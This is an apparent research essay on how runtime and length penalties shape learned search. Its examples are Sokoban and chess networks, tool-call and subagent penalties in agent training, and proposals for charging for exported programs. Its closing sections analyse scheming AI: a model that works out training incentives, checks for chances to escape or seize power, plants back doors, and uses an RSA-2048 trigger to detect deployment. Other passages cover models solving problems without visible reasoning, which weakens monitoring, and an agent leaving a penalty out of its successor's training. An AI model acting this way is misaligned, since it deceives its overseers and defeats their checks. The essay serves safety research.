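In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible, and planning ahead helps a great deal. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each, using a design from earlier work by Guez and colleagues. For each move, the network runs its three layers three times, which gives it nine layers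 of sequential computation. It also carries an internal state from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier work.

The network loses 0.1 points for every step it takes. It gains one point for putting a box on a target and ten for finishing the level. Every step uses the same nine layers, so the loss per step works as a runtime penalty, although the designers built it into the game's score.

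To look for plans, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes, simple models that read information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). One probe predicted, for each square of the grid, which way a box would next move from there. It predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations to change the direction the probe predicted for a box. The box then moved in the new direction in 49% of cases. Many of the failures came from edits that would have pushed a box where it would get stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. Similar edits based on a probe for the player's own path changed behaviour only 7% of the time, so the network acts mostly on its plan for the boxes.

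*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes were hardly needed. The network's state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box or the player will move right from that square. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 plan channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%.

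The network builds its plan from both ends, marking a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target. Its learned weights then extend these paths one square at a time. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can form. When two paths conflict, the one with the higher activations suppresses the other. The same kinds of channels and weights appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

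Whether this counts as learned search depends on how strictly one applies the definition. The network produces alternatives and rejects some of them, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it gives whole plans a value and picks the best. The thinking time a level needed also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines on it. They therefore concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly. The later findings bring it closer to a search, since it discards and replaces parts of routes, but it does this with pieces of a plan rather than whole plans.

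### Thinking time and pacing

Guez and colleagues had already found that the network solves more levels when it gets extra thinking steps before its first move. During these steps, the experimenter keeps showing it the opening position and ignores the moves it chooses. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit fell slightly beyond 16. The gain was larger on harder levels. On levels that the network could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. The probe showed the plan getting longer and more accurate over the thinking steps.

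The trained network also sometimes takes extra time on its own. It walks the player in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, which loses 0.1 points a step and leaves the puzzle unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and suspected that it gives the network time to improve its plan.

The team recorded 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began in the first five steps, when a mistake is most likely to ruin the level. On hard levels, the probe's score for the plan was about 51 out of 100 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at similar moments outside cycles. The score rose by 0.96 a step during cycles and 0.60 a step elsewhere. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the team replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the player followed the same path for at least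 the next 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

The cycles are probably connected with planning, because thinking steps replace them so well. Some cycles may still be accidents, and the network is tiny, with 1.29 million parameters.

Training could favour pacing despite the penalty. Six steps of pacing lose 0.6 points. If we count only the ten points for finishing, pacing is worthwhile when it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. The real threshold is probably lower, because a player stuck in a ruined level keeps losing points until time runs out.

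Pacing also lets the network do more computation than a single forward pass allows. The designers capped each step at nine layers, but the network can take extra steps. Each step that leaves the puzzle unchanged gives it another nine layers, which it can use to continue the same plan because its internal state carries over. A six-step cycle adds 54 layers in sequence. The 120-step limit in the tests allows 1,080 layers, and a game with no time limit and no penalty per step would allow any number.

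A penalty on the computation in each step would therefore miss pacing, and lowering the cap to six layers could lead to more of it. A penalty on the whole episode, such as the loss of 0.1 per step here, does count it. Pacing is not an exported output, because the same network does all the planning and the game only provides the extra steps. It resembles written reasoning, which also spreads a long computation over many capped passes, but a reader can at least look at the reasoning, while an observer of the game sees only a player walking in circles.

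The team extended the network to larger grids and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. It may have failed because it couldn't hold the longer paths steady. In the later study, multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 helped it do so, and it then solved a 40 by 40 level.

The original network had to move at every step, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that could also stand still. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still was 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05, depending on the version. As this penalty fell, the player stood still more and walked in circles less, which is further evidence that most pacing is for planning. The total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed about the same or fell slightly,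 even when the penalty for standing still was half that for moving. So a lower penalty changed how the network took its thinking time but did not make it take more, at least over this narrow range. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

A single forward pass can also contain some planning. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search run by separate software. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It picks a move in one pass and still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

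The researchers wanted positions that rules of thumb would not be enough to solve. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They then altered each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, in a way that changed Leela's move but barely affected the weaker network's. Finally, they ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If the output changed a lot, that square held information the network needed.

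Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. This effect was more than three times as large as the largest effect from any unrelated square.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from that later square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also read the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

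These results come from positions chosen to show look-ahead, many of which involved sacrifices. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines, but that this varies strongly between positions.

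Finding a good move doesn't guarantee that the network plays it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move appeared in a middle layer but was replaced by the final one. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead still worked normally, and in 97% of cases the network's own estimate of who would win was better for the right move than for the one it chose. The late layers had shifted towards safer play. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, Leela got 71.7% of these puzzles right.

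So a network can complete a search-like computation and then not use the result. A runtime penalty would still count that computation, and might lead training to remove it where it doesn't affect the output. Leela had no such penalty, and every pass takes 15 layers whether or not the look-ahead helps. Its training may instead have encouraged look-ahead, because the network learns to predict how often the explicit search visits each move. Its parameters therefore store some of what a much longer search found. Hubinger and colleagues expected outer training under a penalty to have a similar effect.

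### Learning from examples within a forward pass

In Hubinger's example, the model finds an image classifier, which it must then run, whereas it would not have to run a chess move. The nearest thing researchers have studied in transformers is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters.

Jenner and colleagues list work from 2023 by von Oswald, Akyürek and others among the interesting cases of learned optimization. The best-known proposal in this area is that the layers of a transformer can carry out gradient descent on the examples in the input. For straight-line relationships, the mathematics is simple. Suppose the model has to predict y from x as y = w·x and starts from w = 0. After one step of gradient descent at learning rate η, its prediction for a new input x is

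prediction = η·Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

where the sum runs over the examples. An attention layer compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up stored values according to how well they match. Without the usual normalisation, it can compute exactly this sum, and later layers can repeat the step on the error that remains.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves w from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. For a new input of 3, the prediction rises from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, and the correct answer is 6. A network that does one step per layer would find a rule and apply it within a single pass, and its number of layers would limit how close w gets to 2.

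But a direct calculation can give the same answer. Dividing the sum of x·y by the sum of x² gives 10/5, or 2, in one step. A network that predicts 6 could be using either method, so correct predictions are weak evidence of an inner learning algorithm. Jenner and colleagues caution that this work used simple problems and models trained for research, and that a single simple algorithm was enough to solve each task. The transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained are another reason for caution, because they relied on direct counting or stored answers.

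An ordinary language model shows some evidence of a related process. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes puzzles in which two facts share a link that the text never mentions. A prompt might pair Osaka with Tokyo and Marseille with Paris, and then give Guadalajara. The model could reach the answer, Mexico City, by going from Guadalajara to its country and then to the capital. Gemma-2-27B reached high accuracy with 20 examples, and its activations suggested that it first worked out the missing link and then used it to answer. This is reasoning in two stages, but it doesn't show the model comparing alternative procedures.

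The straight-line example is also of limited use for the argument about penalties, because applying any value of w the model finds takes one multiplication. All candidates run equally fast, so a runtime penalty could shorten the search but would have no slow solution to remove.

### What language models solve without writing

Nobody has analyzed a frontier language model's reasoning in the detail possible for the Sokoban network. But researchers can measure how hard a problem such a model can solve without writing out intermediate steps.

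The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this because human overseers rely on reading a model's reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

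The institute's test used mathematics problems graded by how long a strong competition student would take to solve them. GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute problems without writing out its working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Models tested earlier had solved only problems rated at six minutes or less.

A length penalty can therefore leave more work uncounted now. The test doesn't measure how much of that work is search, because forty minutes of a student's time can't be converted into a number of steps in a network, and a model may instantly recognise something that a student has to derive.

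Some evidence suggests that stored knowledge explains much of the gain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links the ability to reason without writing to lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any further training). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved the ability to reason without writing. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by draganover, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at solving problems without writing.

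If the depth of OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as the company's chief scientist says, extra layers alone seem unlikely to explain a rise from six minutes to 40. Training on next-token prediction rewards a model for getting as much as it can out of each pass and does not penalize the computation it uses to do so. A length penalty adds to this existing pressure.

### Routes, moves and programs

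Of these cases, the Sokoban network comes closest to inside execution as the earlier formulas describe it. Its solution is a route, which takes one step per move to follow. Each step loses 0.1 points whether the network is thinking or moving, so the same penalty applies to both the search and the run of the solution. If the network could either start a 50-move route at once or pace for six steps and find a 40-move route, the first option would take 50 steps and the second 46. Thinking longer to find the shorter route would therefore score higher, provided both routes finish the level.

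The bound on excess run cost implies that if standing still is penalized half as much as moving, each thinking step saved justifies at most half an extra move. Networks trained with the lower penalty should therefore choose shorter routes, other things being equal. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked standing still, pacing and levels solved, but comparing route lengths across the four penalties would test the bound more directly. The comparison would need to account for levels that only some versions solve.

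Even a clear result would concern routes on a grid, where a solution's runtime is simply the route's length. A network can tell a long route from a short one by laying it out, but it may have to run a program to find out how long it takes. The networks in these studies plan within a fixed amount of computation per pass, and in one case extend a plan over many passes. The forwarding problem concerns networks that search through general procedures and then run the one they pick. None of the studies shows such a network, or trains one under different runtime penalties to see whether its solutions get faster.

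A suitable test would give a small recurrent network a few labelled examples of an unfamiliar task. The network could compute for any number of steps, with a fixed penalty for each, and would apply the procedure it found to either one new case or 500. If the penalty affects which procedures the network finds, they should be faster when there are more cases.

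## Ways to charge for exported work

Exporting a solution lets it run outside the penalty, but it also gives the developer a copy to run on any input and time, so the developer can penalize the model for that runtime. If the model keeps the solution inside its network, the developer sees only the total runtime and can't separate the solution's share from the search's. On this view, exported work escapes the penalty only because developers haven't extended the penalty to it, and it is easier to penalize than internal work.

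In the earlier search through 1,000 candidates, penalising an exported copy could change which candidate is favoured. The original penalty favoured the 900th candidate, which spends five steps checking whether training has ended, over the 1,000th, which makes no such check. Suppose the model exports whichever candidate it picks, and the developer penalises each step of the exported program at 300 times the usual rate. The total penalty is then 10,805 + 300 × 15 = 15,305 for the candidate with the check and 12,000 + 300 × 10 = 15,000 for the one without it, so the one without it is favoured. Any rate above about 240 times the usual one has the same effect. The developer might also find the check just by reading the program.

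James Lucassen tried to put this advantage to use in two proposals, both part of his work on the forwarding problem.

### A discounted tool for testing candidates

Lucassen's first proposal leaves the final run inside the model and moves the testing out. In his breakdown of a searching model's runtime, n(m + f + l) + f*, the final run f* was a tiny share of the total. The proposal raises that share by making the tests cheaper:

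1. The developer gives the model a tool that accepts a program, runs it on a training set of the developer's choosing, and returns the program's average loss over the whole set.
2. The penalty counts steps inside the tool at a discount, so the model saves runtime by using the tool instead of running its own tests.
3. With the cost of running and scoring candidates (f and l) discounted, f* makes up more of the total, and an ordinary runtime penalty puts more pressure on it.

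The tool returns only an average because a model that received the answer to each case could also use the tool for its final run.

If steps inside the tool carried no penalty, any search inside a submitted program would carry none either. Lucassen instead discounts the penalty and applies the discount again at each level. If steps inside the tool count at a tenth of the usual rate, and a program running there submits another program, the second program's steps count at a hundredth. He hoped the final run would then account for most of the penalty at every level.

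This can fail if steps inside the tool count at too low a rate. For the same 1,000 candidates, counting those steps at 1% of the usual rate cuts the charged total from 12,010 steps to 1,120.

| Change | Saving without the tool | Saving with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the final run alone (f*) | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Halve every candidate's runtime (f and f*) | 42% | 5% |
| Halve the cost of generating candidates (m) | 4% | 45% |

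The final run counts for slightly more with the tool, but most of the total now comes from generating candidates. The penalty used to at least push the search towards a generally fast class of programs, but now it mostly favours programs that are quick to generate, which is close to a preference for simple ones. Lucassen accepted that the tool would make things worse in such cases.

Lucassen also saw that a model given a steep discount could disguise unrelated calculations as programs to test. For instance, to find out whether a large number is prime, it could submit a program that scores well only if the number is prime, then read the answer off the loss. He thought such misuse would be unpredictable. Another problem he saw is that the developer has to supply suitable training sets, which is hard when nobody knows which subtasks the model will run searches on.

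### A model that answers or writes out a learner

The second proposal tries to get the whole search out into the open. It gives the model two outputs, or heads:

1. The first head produces a 0 or a 1.
2. If it produces a 0, the second head's output is the answer, and the penalty depends on how long the model ran.
3. If it produces a 1, the developer runs the model again and treats the second head's output as a learning algorithm.
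4. The developer runs that algorithm on the original input and gives it the same choice between answering and writing out another algorithm.
5. The chain ends when some program answers directly. That program's runtime sets the penalty for the original model and for every algorithm in between.

The penalty therefore applies to n(m + f + l) + f* for a model that searches internally, but only to f* for one that writes out its search. Lucassen expected this difference to lead models to write out their hidden searches as code, which the developer could run and time even if nobody could read it.

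It is hard to decide what input the model should get on its second run. If it gets the original input, it can spend any amount of time computing the answer, x, and then write a program that consists of "return x". The program runs almost instantly, so the penalty is close to zero, because it doesn't cover the run in which the model computed x. If the model instead gets something unrelated to the original input, it can't compute the answer in advance, but it also can't work out which learning algorithm would suit the task. Lucassen wanted to give it enough information to choose a learning algorithm but too little to compute the answer, and found no general way to do this.

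Some tasks divide naturally into writing a solution and running it. In Hubinger's image example, the developer could show the model the labelled examples, collect the classifier it writes, and only then supply the image to classify.

Even then, nothing limits the programs higher up the chain, which can be enormously long and slow. The developer could also add a weak penalty on those programs, but speed penalties tend to make a search consider fewer kinds of program, which might exclude the fastest solutions. Lucassen thought this might be an easier version of the forwarding problem, since the programs in the chain would only have to keep fast solutions available to the next program, not prefer them.

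### Where the work goes

Both proposals charge less for some computation than for the rest, and in both the model can move work to where the rate is lower. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps if the model does it before writing anything, or 3,000 steps if the exported program does it. Ignoring the cost of writing, different rates have these effects:

| Rate per step in the model | Rate per step in the program | Cheaper place for the work | Charge | Steps actually run |
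|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Program | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | Program | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 1 | Model | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | Model | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first row is like an ordinary length penalty, and the third is like the two-headed model. In the third row, the work happens to be done where it takes fewer steps, but it would be done there even if that took the model a million steps. Only equal rates guarantee that the option with the lowest penalty uses the least computation.

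At equal rates, however, the penalty for a long search is again much larger than the penalty for the final run. The 300-fold rate that exposed the five-step check gives the model a reason to use up to 300 steps of its own to save one step of the program's. If the model doesn't know what input the program will get, it has to use those steps to find a faster method, as the developer intended, but if it does know, it can use them to work out the answer. A high rate on exported runs therefore only works if the model has to write the program before it sees the input.

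### Safe tools

Adam Jermyn's *Give the AI safe tools* proposes an approach that would encourage some work to move outside the model. Jermyn observes that certain tools, such as a way of searching over programs or a model of what people value, are useful to an AI for many tasks. The versions that are easiest to find may be dangerous, and training doesn't distinguish them from safe versions that perform equally well. Developers could try to make such tools useless for the task, or bias training towards safe versions, perhaps with a speed prior. Jermyn suggests instead that they build a safe version and give it to the AI. For example, an AI with a tool that searches only over simple, non-deceptive programs might not develop its own search.

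A runtime penalty on the model's own steps would support this plan, because the model would be penalized less for using a tool whose runtime isn't counted than for doing the same work internally. The developer would then be relying on the tool being safe rather than on the penalty covering the tool's work.

Jermyn describes three ways the plan could fail. A very capable AI might build better tools than the ones it has. Developers could watch for this by logging tool use, and Jermyn says they should be quite worried if a model stops using their tools as it gets larger. A weaker AI might struggle to use the tools at all. Jermyn worries most that the AI might use a tool in some unexpected way. If training strongly rewards it for using an ineffective tool, it might make that tool part of a more effective and more dangerous one.

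Jermyn also asked how hard it would be to get models to use the tools that developers provide. For ordinary tools this is no longer much of an obstacle, since current agents routinely use interpreters and saved programs. A search tool that reliably excludes deceptive programs is much harder to build, because someone has to be able to recognize those programs.

### Four ways to charge an agent

Developers who train agents have practical reasons to charge for outside work, because tools and subagents take time and cost money. Their methods count different things, and this affects which solutions the methods favour. Suppose a model exports solution A or B from the earlier example, which then runs 500 times. Finding and writing the solution takes 1,040 steps for A and 1,540 for B. The table adds a charge for the outside work to these totals.

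| Charge on outside work | Total for A | Total for B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps per tool call, with all runs in one call | 1,140 | 1,640 | A |
| Time limit of 250,000 steps | 1,040 | 1,540 | A |
| Measured running time | 201,040 | 26,540 | B |
| Slowest of 500 copies running in parallel | 1,440 | 1,590 | A |

### Penalties on tool calls

Agent training has often just capped the number of tool calls per attempt, as *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) notes. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, instead made each extra call reduce the reward for a correct answer. In one version of their method, the reward for an attempt with m calls depends on

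cos(mπ / (2m + c))

where c sets how tolerant the penalty is. With c at 2, this is 1 for no calls, 0.71 for one and 0.38 for three. Another version compares each attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest calls. The method cut calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy.

Wang and colleagues based their penalty on the number of tool calls because that number is simple and applies to any tool. A one-second call and a one-hour call therefore count the same, and a model can reduce the penalty by packing several jobs into one long program. They also wanted the model to do more of the work itself, because they worried that models that rely on tools fail to develop their own reasoning.

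Such a penalty can make a model write less as well as make fewer calls. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to check scientific claims. Adding an efficiency reward of the same kind cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and the average response from about 2,760 tokens to 1,362, while accuracy rose by four to five percentage points on two tests. Some of what agents do is unnecessary, so a penalty can remove that work without moving it elsewhere.

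In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need several tools. They judged that the models could have dropped or merged 68% of the tool calls without losing the evidence for the answer. Their training method sets a fixed budget of calls for each task in advance, so an extra call uses a third of the budget on a task that needs three calls and a tenth on one that needs ten. Repeated calls count twice. The penalty also rises when the model fails to gather evidence it should have, so the model can't reduce the penalty by giving up early.

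With this charge, the largest of the three models, with 27 billion parameters, went from 10.7 calls per question to 5.2, while its success rate on GAIA rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. Token use also fell. For the 9-billion-parameter model, over half of the reduction came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, almost all of which had failed.

The results were worse where there was less waste to remove. The nine-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on each of four other benchmarks, whose questions mostly need only two pieces of information. On one, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the setting that saves the most calls.

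A penalty on calls can also almost eliminate tool use. When Ye and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model with Wang and colleagues' method, its tool use fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after 300 training steps. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that strong penalties early in training can teach models to avoid tools before they learn when tools help. Methods that adjust for this have done better. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) reports that training a model first to solve its tasks and then to rely less on tools cut calls by orders of magnitude and raised accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the penalty to each problem's difficulty. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

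None of these penalties distinguishes a fast tool from a slow one, so they wouldn't favour B over A.

### Time limits and measured speed

Code models trained only for correctness write programs that are much slower than they could be. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, cite a test in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct changes to software 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speed-up that experts did. We would expect this result if training did not penalize the running time of exported programs.

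Adding running time to the reward was difficult. When Chambon and colleagues simply rewarded shorter total times, their measure of fast, correct solutions rose by 15%, but the share of correct solutions fell by 2–4%. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small disturbances could decide which program looked faster. When they timed the same program again on the machines that were also doing the training, its rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points.

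They wrote tests with larger inputs, timed the programs on separate machines, and compared several ways of using the times. One was a time limit, which penalizes a program only if it runs over. If the limit is too strict, almost every attempt fails and the model has nothing to learn from. Another was to let each program finish and rank its time against those of human programmers' solutions. With the best combinations, the share of a 32-billion-parameter model's solutions that were both correct and at least as fast as the median human solution rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, without reducing overall correctness.

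The gains from better algorithms, such as sorting a list instead of trying every pair, were smaller. The trained model made improvements of this kind at a rate of 13%, compared with 22% for the fastest human solutions. These improvements matter most when a program later runs on much larger inputs.

Other groups have dealt with noisy timing differently. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to speed up existing programs. A simulated processor counts the clock ticks each program takes, and the count is the same on every run. The reward is the speed-up factor, so returning the original program gets a reward of 1. A program that takes more than three times as long as the original gets 0. *RLPF* (2026), which describes runtime as a fragile reward, ranks failed programs by how far they got and correct ones by how much of the gap to an expert's program they close.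 This worked more reliably than rewarding correctness or runtime alone.

In the setting Chambon and colleagues study, the model knows the problem but writes its program without seeing the test cases. This provides the dividing line Lucassen was looking for, because "return x" fails the tests and the model can only do well with a method that works on inputs it hasn't seen.

These rewards penalize the program's running time but not the reasoning that produced it. A model could write 50,000 tokens of analysis to save a millisecond. Adding a length penalty would cover both, but the developer would have to decide how many tokens to treat as equivalent to a second of running time.

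### The slowest chain of subagents

Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that learns to direct a team of subagents. Training updates only the main agent, or orchestrator, while the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions. The training limits what the report calls critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (main agent's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t)

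Suppose the main agent takes one step to launch three subagents, which take 20, 30 and 100 steps. The stage counts as 101 critical steps, although the team has taken 151 in total. If the main agent splits the 100-step job between two subagents that take 50 steps each, the count falls to 51 and the total stays at 151. If it also launches 50 more subagents that take 50 steps each and achieve nothing, the count is still 51, but the total rises to 2,651.

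According to the report, launching more subagents brings little benefit under this measure unless it shortens the slowest branch. However, the measure doesn't penalize the extra subagents. By contrast, *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a penalty on tool use that counts every parallel call separately.

Moonshot used two extra rewards early in training. One encouraged the orchestrator to launch subagents, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself. The other rewarded subagents for finishing their jobs, to discourage the orchestrator from launching many of them for no purpose. Moonshot reduced both rewards to zero by the end of training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), this prevents the orchestrator from earning the extra rewards through unnecessary work. The survey adds that Moonshot has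 published too little detail for others to reproduce the method.

The team of agents reached a given level of performance on a broad web-search benchmark 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, it scored 78.4%, against 60.6% for a single agent. These are large gains in speed and accuracy, but the team may still have used much more computation in total. According to Kimi's announcement, a team can have up to 100 subagents and take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. If 100 subagents split 1,500 steps equally in a single stage, the critical-steps measure would count only 15 of them, plus the orchestrator's own steps.

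Outside testing suggests that some of this parallel work saves no time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but it saved no more time by running them in parallel than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

Moonshot also has a separate method for limiting tokens. Models trained under a rigid token budget had trouble using extra tokens later on hard problems that needed them. Moonshot therefore alternated between training with and without a budget, and applied the budget only to problems the model usually solved. On an earlier Kimi model, this cut output by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance.

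### Tools and successors that outlast training

If people will use a tool for months, training has to score it before most of its runs take place. Current methods may reward the tool without penalizing its runtime at all. *SEARL* (2026), for example, trains agents to build a store of reusable tools. It rewards an agent for creating a tool in the correct format, for calls that execute successfully and for solving the task, but none of these rewards depends on how long the tool runs.

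A developer could measure the tool's running time during training and multiply it by the number of uses they expect. A rough estimate of that number would often be enough. At equal rates, any estimate of two or more uses favours B over A, so estimates of ten and 10,000 lead to the same choice. Accuracy matters more when the tools' running times are close. If B, which takes 500 more steps to find, saved only one step per run, the developer would have to know whether people would use it more than 500 times.

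The running time itself may be harder to predict, because people may give the tool larger inputs than the tests did. Timing it at two sizes would help. The program that tries every pair of numbers makes about 500,000 comparisons on a list of 1,000 and about two million on a list of 2,000. Since doubling the list quadruples the work, the developer can expect a list of a million to take a very long time. Of the four charges, only the one based on measured running time can take this growth into account. A penalty on calls would miss it, and so would a time limit unless the test inputs were large enough to make the slow program fail.

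Developers could also record how long tools run after release and use the totals as a penalty when they train the next model. This would count actual runs, but the penalty would train a later version of the model that wrote the tools.

A successor agent's running time is even harder to penalise, because it depends on what people ask the agent to do and how much the agent decides to search. A short test may therefore predict it poorly. Whoever controls the machines can stop the successor after a set number of steps, even if nobody could have predicted its running time during training. Like other time limits, this rules out only the slowest behaviour.

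If an agent trains its successor with tools the developer controls, the developer can build a runtime penalty into them. The penalty would then apply to the successor's training, whatever the first agent's search selects. But an agent that writes its own training script can leave the penalty out, and if the penalty lowers the successor's benchmark score, training gives the agent an incentive to do so.

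## What this means for the argument that scheming is too slow

Safety researchers hope that runtime penalties will discourage scheming because a schemer has to do reasoning that an honest model can skip. How strongly a penalty discourages it depends on how long the reasoning takes and how often the model has to repeat it. A model that can write out some of the reasoning for later may have to do that part only once.

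### How much reasoning a schemer adds

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three parts. A schemer wants something beyond the current training episode, so it has to work out that doing well in training will help it get that later. It also has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it could now escape or seize power. In the meantime, it may work against its developers, for example by putting back doors in their code, which takes effort to do and to hide. This sabotage is optional, and training penalizes it if it lowers the score.

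To estimate the size of the first part, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take just under 10,000 sequential steps per input. Suppose the model needs at least ten steps to decide to do well in training, and doesn't start the task until it has decided. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task.

However, a schemer can have a simpler goal. An honest model has to represent what training rewards, but a schemer can want almost anything, because nearly any long-term goal gives it a reason to do well in training. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, or a million parameters. The simpler goal therefore saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, while the decision takes 0.1% of the computation, a share a thousand times larger. He thinks it would be strange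 if the smaller saving mattered more, though he calls the calculation initial and hazy. It also assumes that saving a given percentage of parameters matters about as much in training as saving the same percentage of computation, which may not be true.

The 0.1% depends on how deep the network is. In this example, ten steps are one layer out of 1,000. Carlsmith notes that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers, and one layer of 120 would be 0.8%. A decision might well take several layers. But a layer can do many things in parallel, so the model might start on the task while still thinking about training, and then the decision would take almost nothing away from the task.

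A standard forward pass takes a fixed time, so scheming within a pass adds nothing to the runtime. Training discourages this scheming only if it uses capacity that the task needs. A penalty on output length applies to scheming only when the model writes it out.

Carlsmith expects the checking to take more effort than the decision, at least for models only somewhat better than humans, because developers can set traps. He compares the checking to judging whether the moment is right for a coup in a country where the police watch everyone and keep tempting people to break the law. Developers can therefore make scheming slower by testing for it more cleverly, a point Colognese also makes.

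It's less clear that deception in general is slower. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a teammate's analysis when the truth would lose you a raise. The models mostly chose honesty even when they had to answer at once. They chose it more often after reasoning, and generally more often the longer they reasoned, so a length penalty could make a model less honest in these dilemmas. But Yuan and colleagues tested which option a model recommends, and a model can recommend honesty while pursuing a hidden goal, or recommend deception without having one.

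### Shavit's three models

Carlsmith's comparison weighs speed against simplicity, and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* does the same for three kinds of model that search in pursuit of a goal:

- A fast honest model stores a good stand-in for the goal that training rewards, and starts pursuing it straight away.
- A simple deceptive model stores only the simplest possible goal. In every episode it works out that it has to do well in training first, and then what training rewards.
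- A fast deceptive model stores both goals and a test for whether it is still in training. If it is, the model pursues the rewarded goal. If not, it pursues its own.

The test could be whether the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody had factored it when Shavit wrote. Developers couldn't include the factors in a training example, so a model that sees them can conclude that training is over.

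| Model | Speed | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | Fastest | In between |
| Fast deceptive | Slightly slower, because of the test | Most complex |
| Simple deceptive | Slowest | Simplest |

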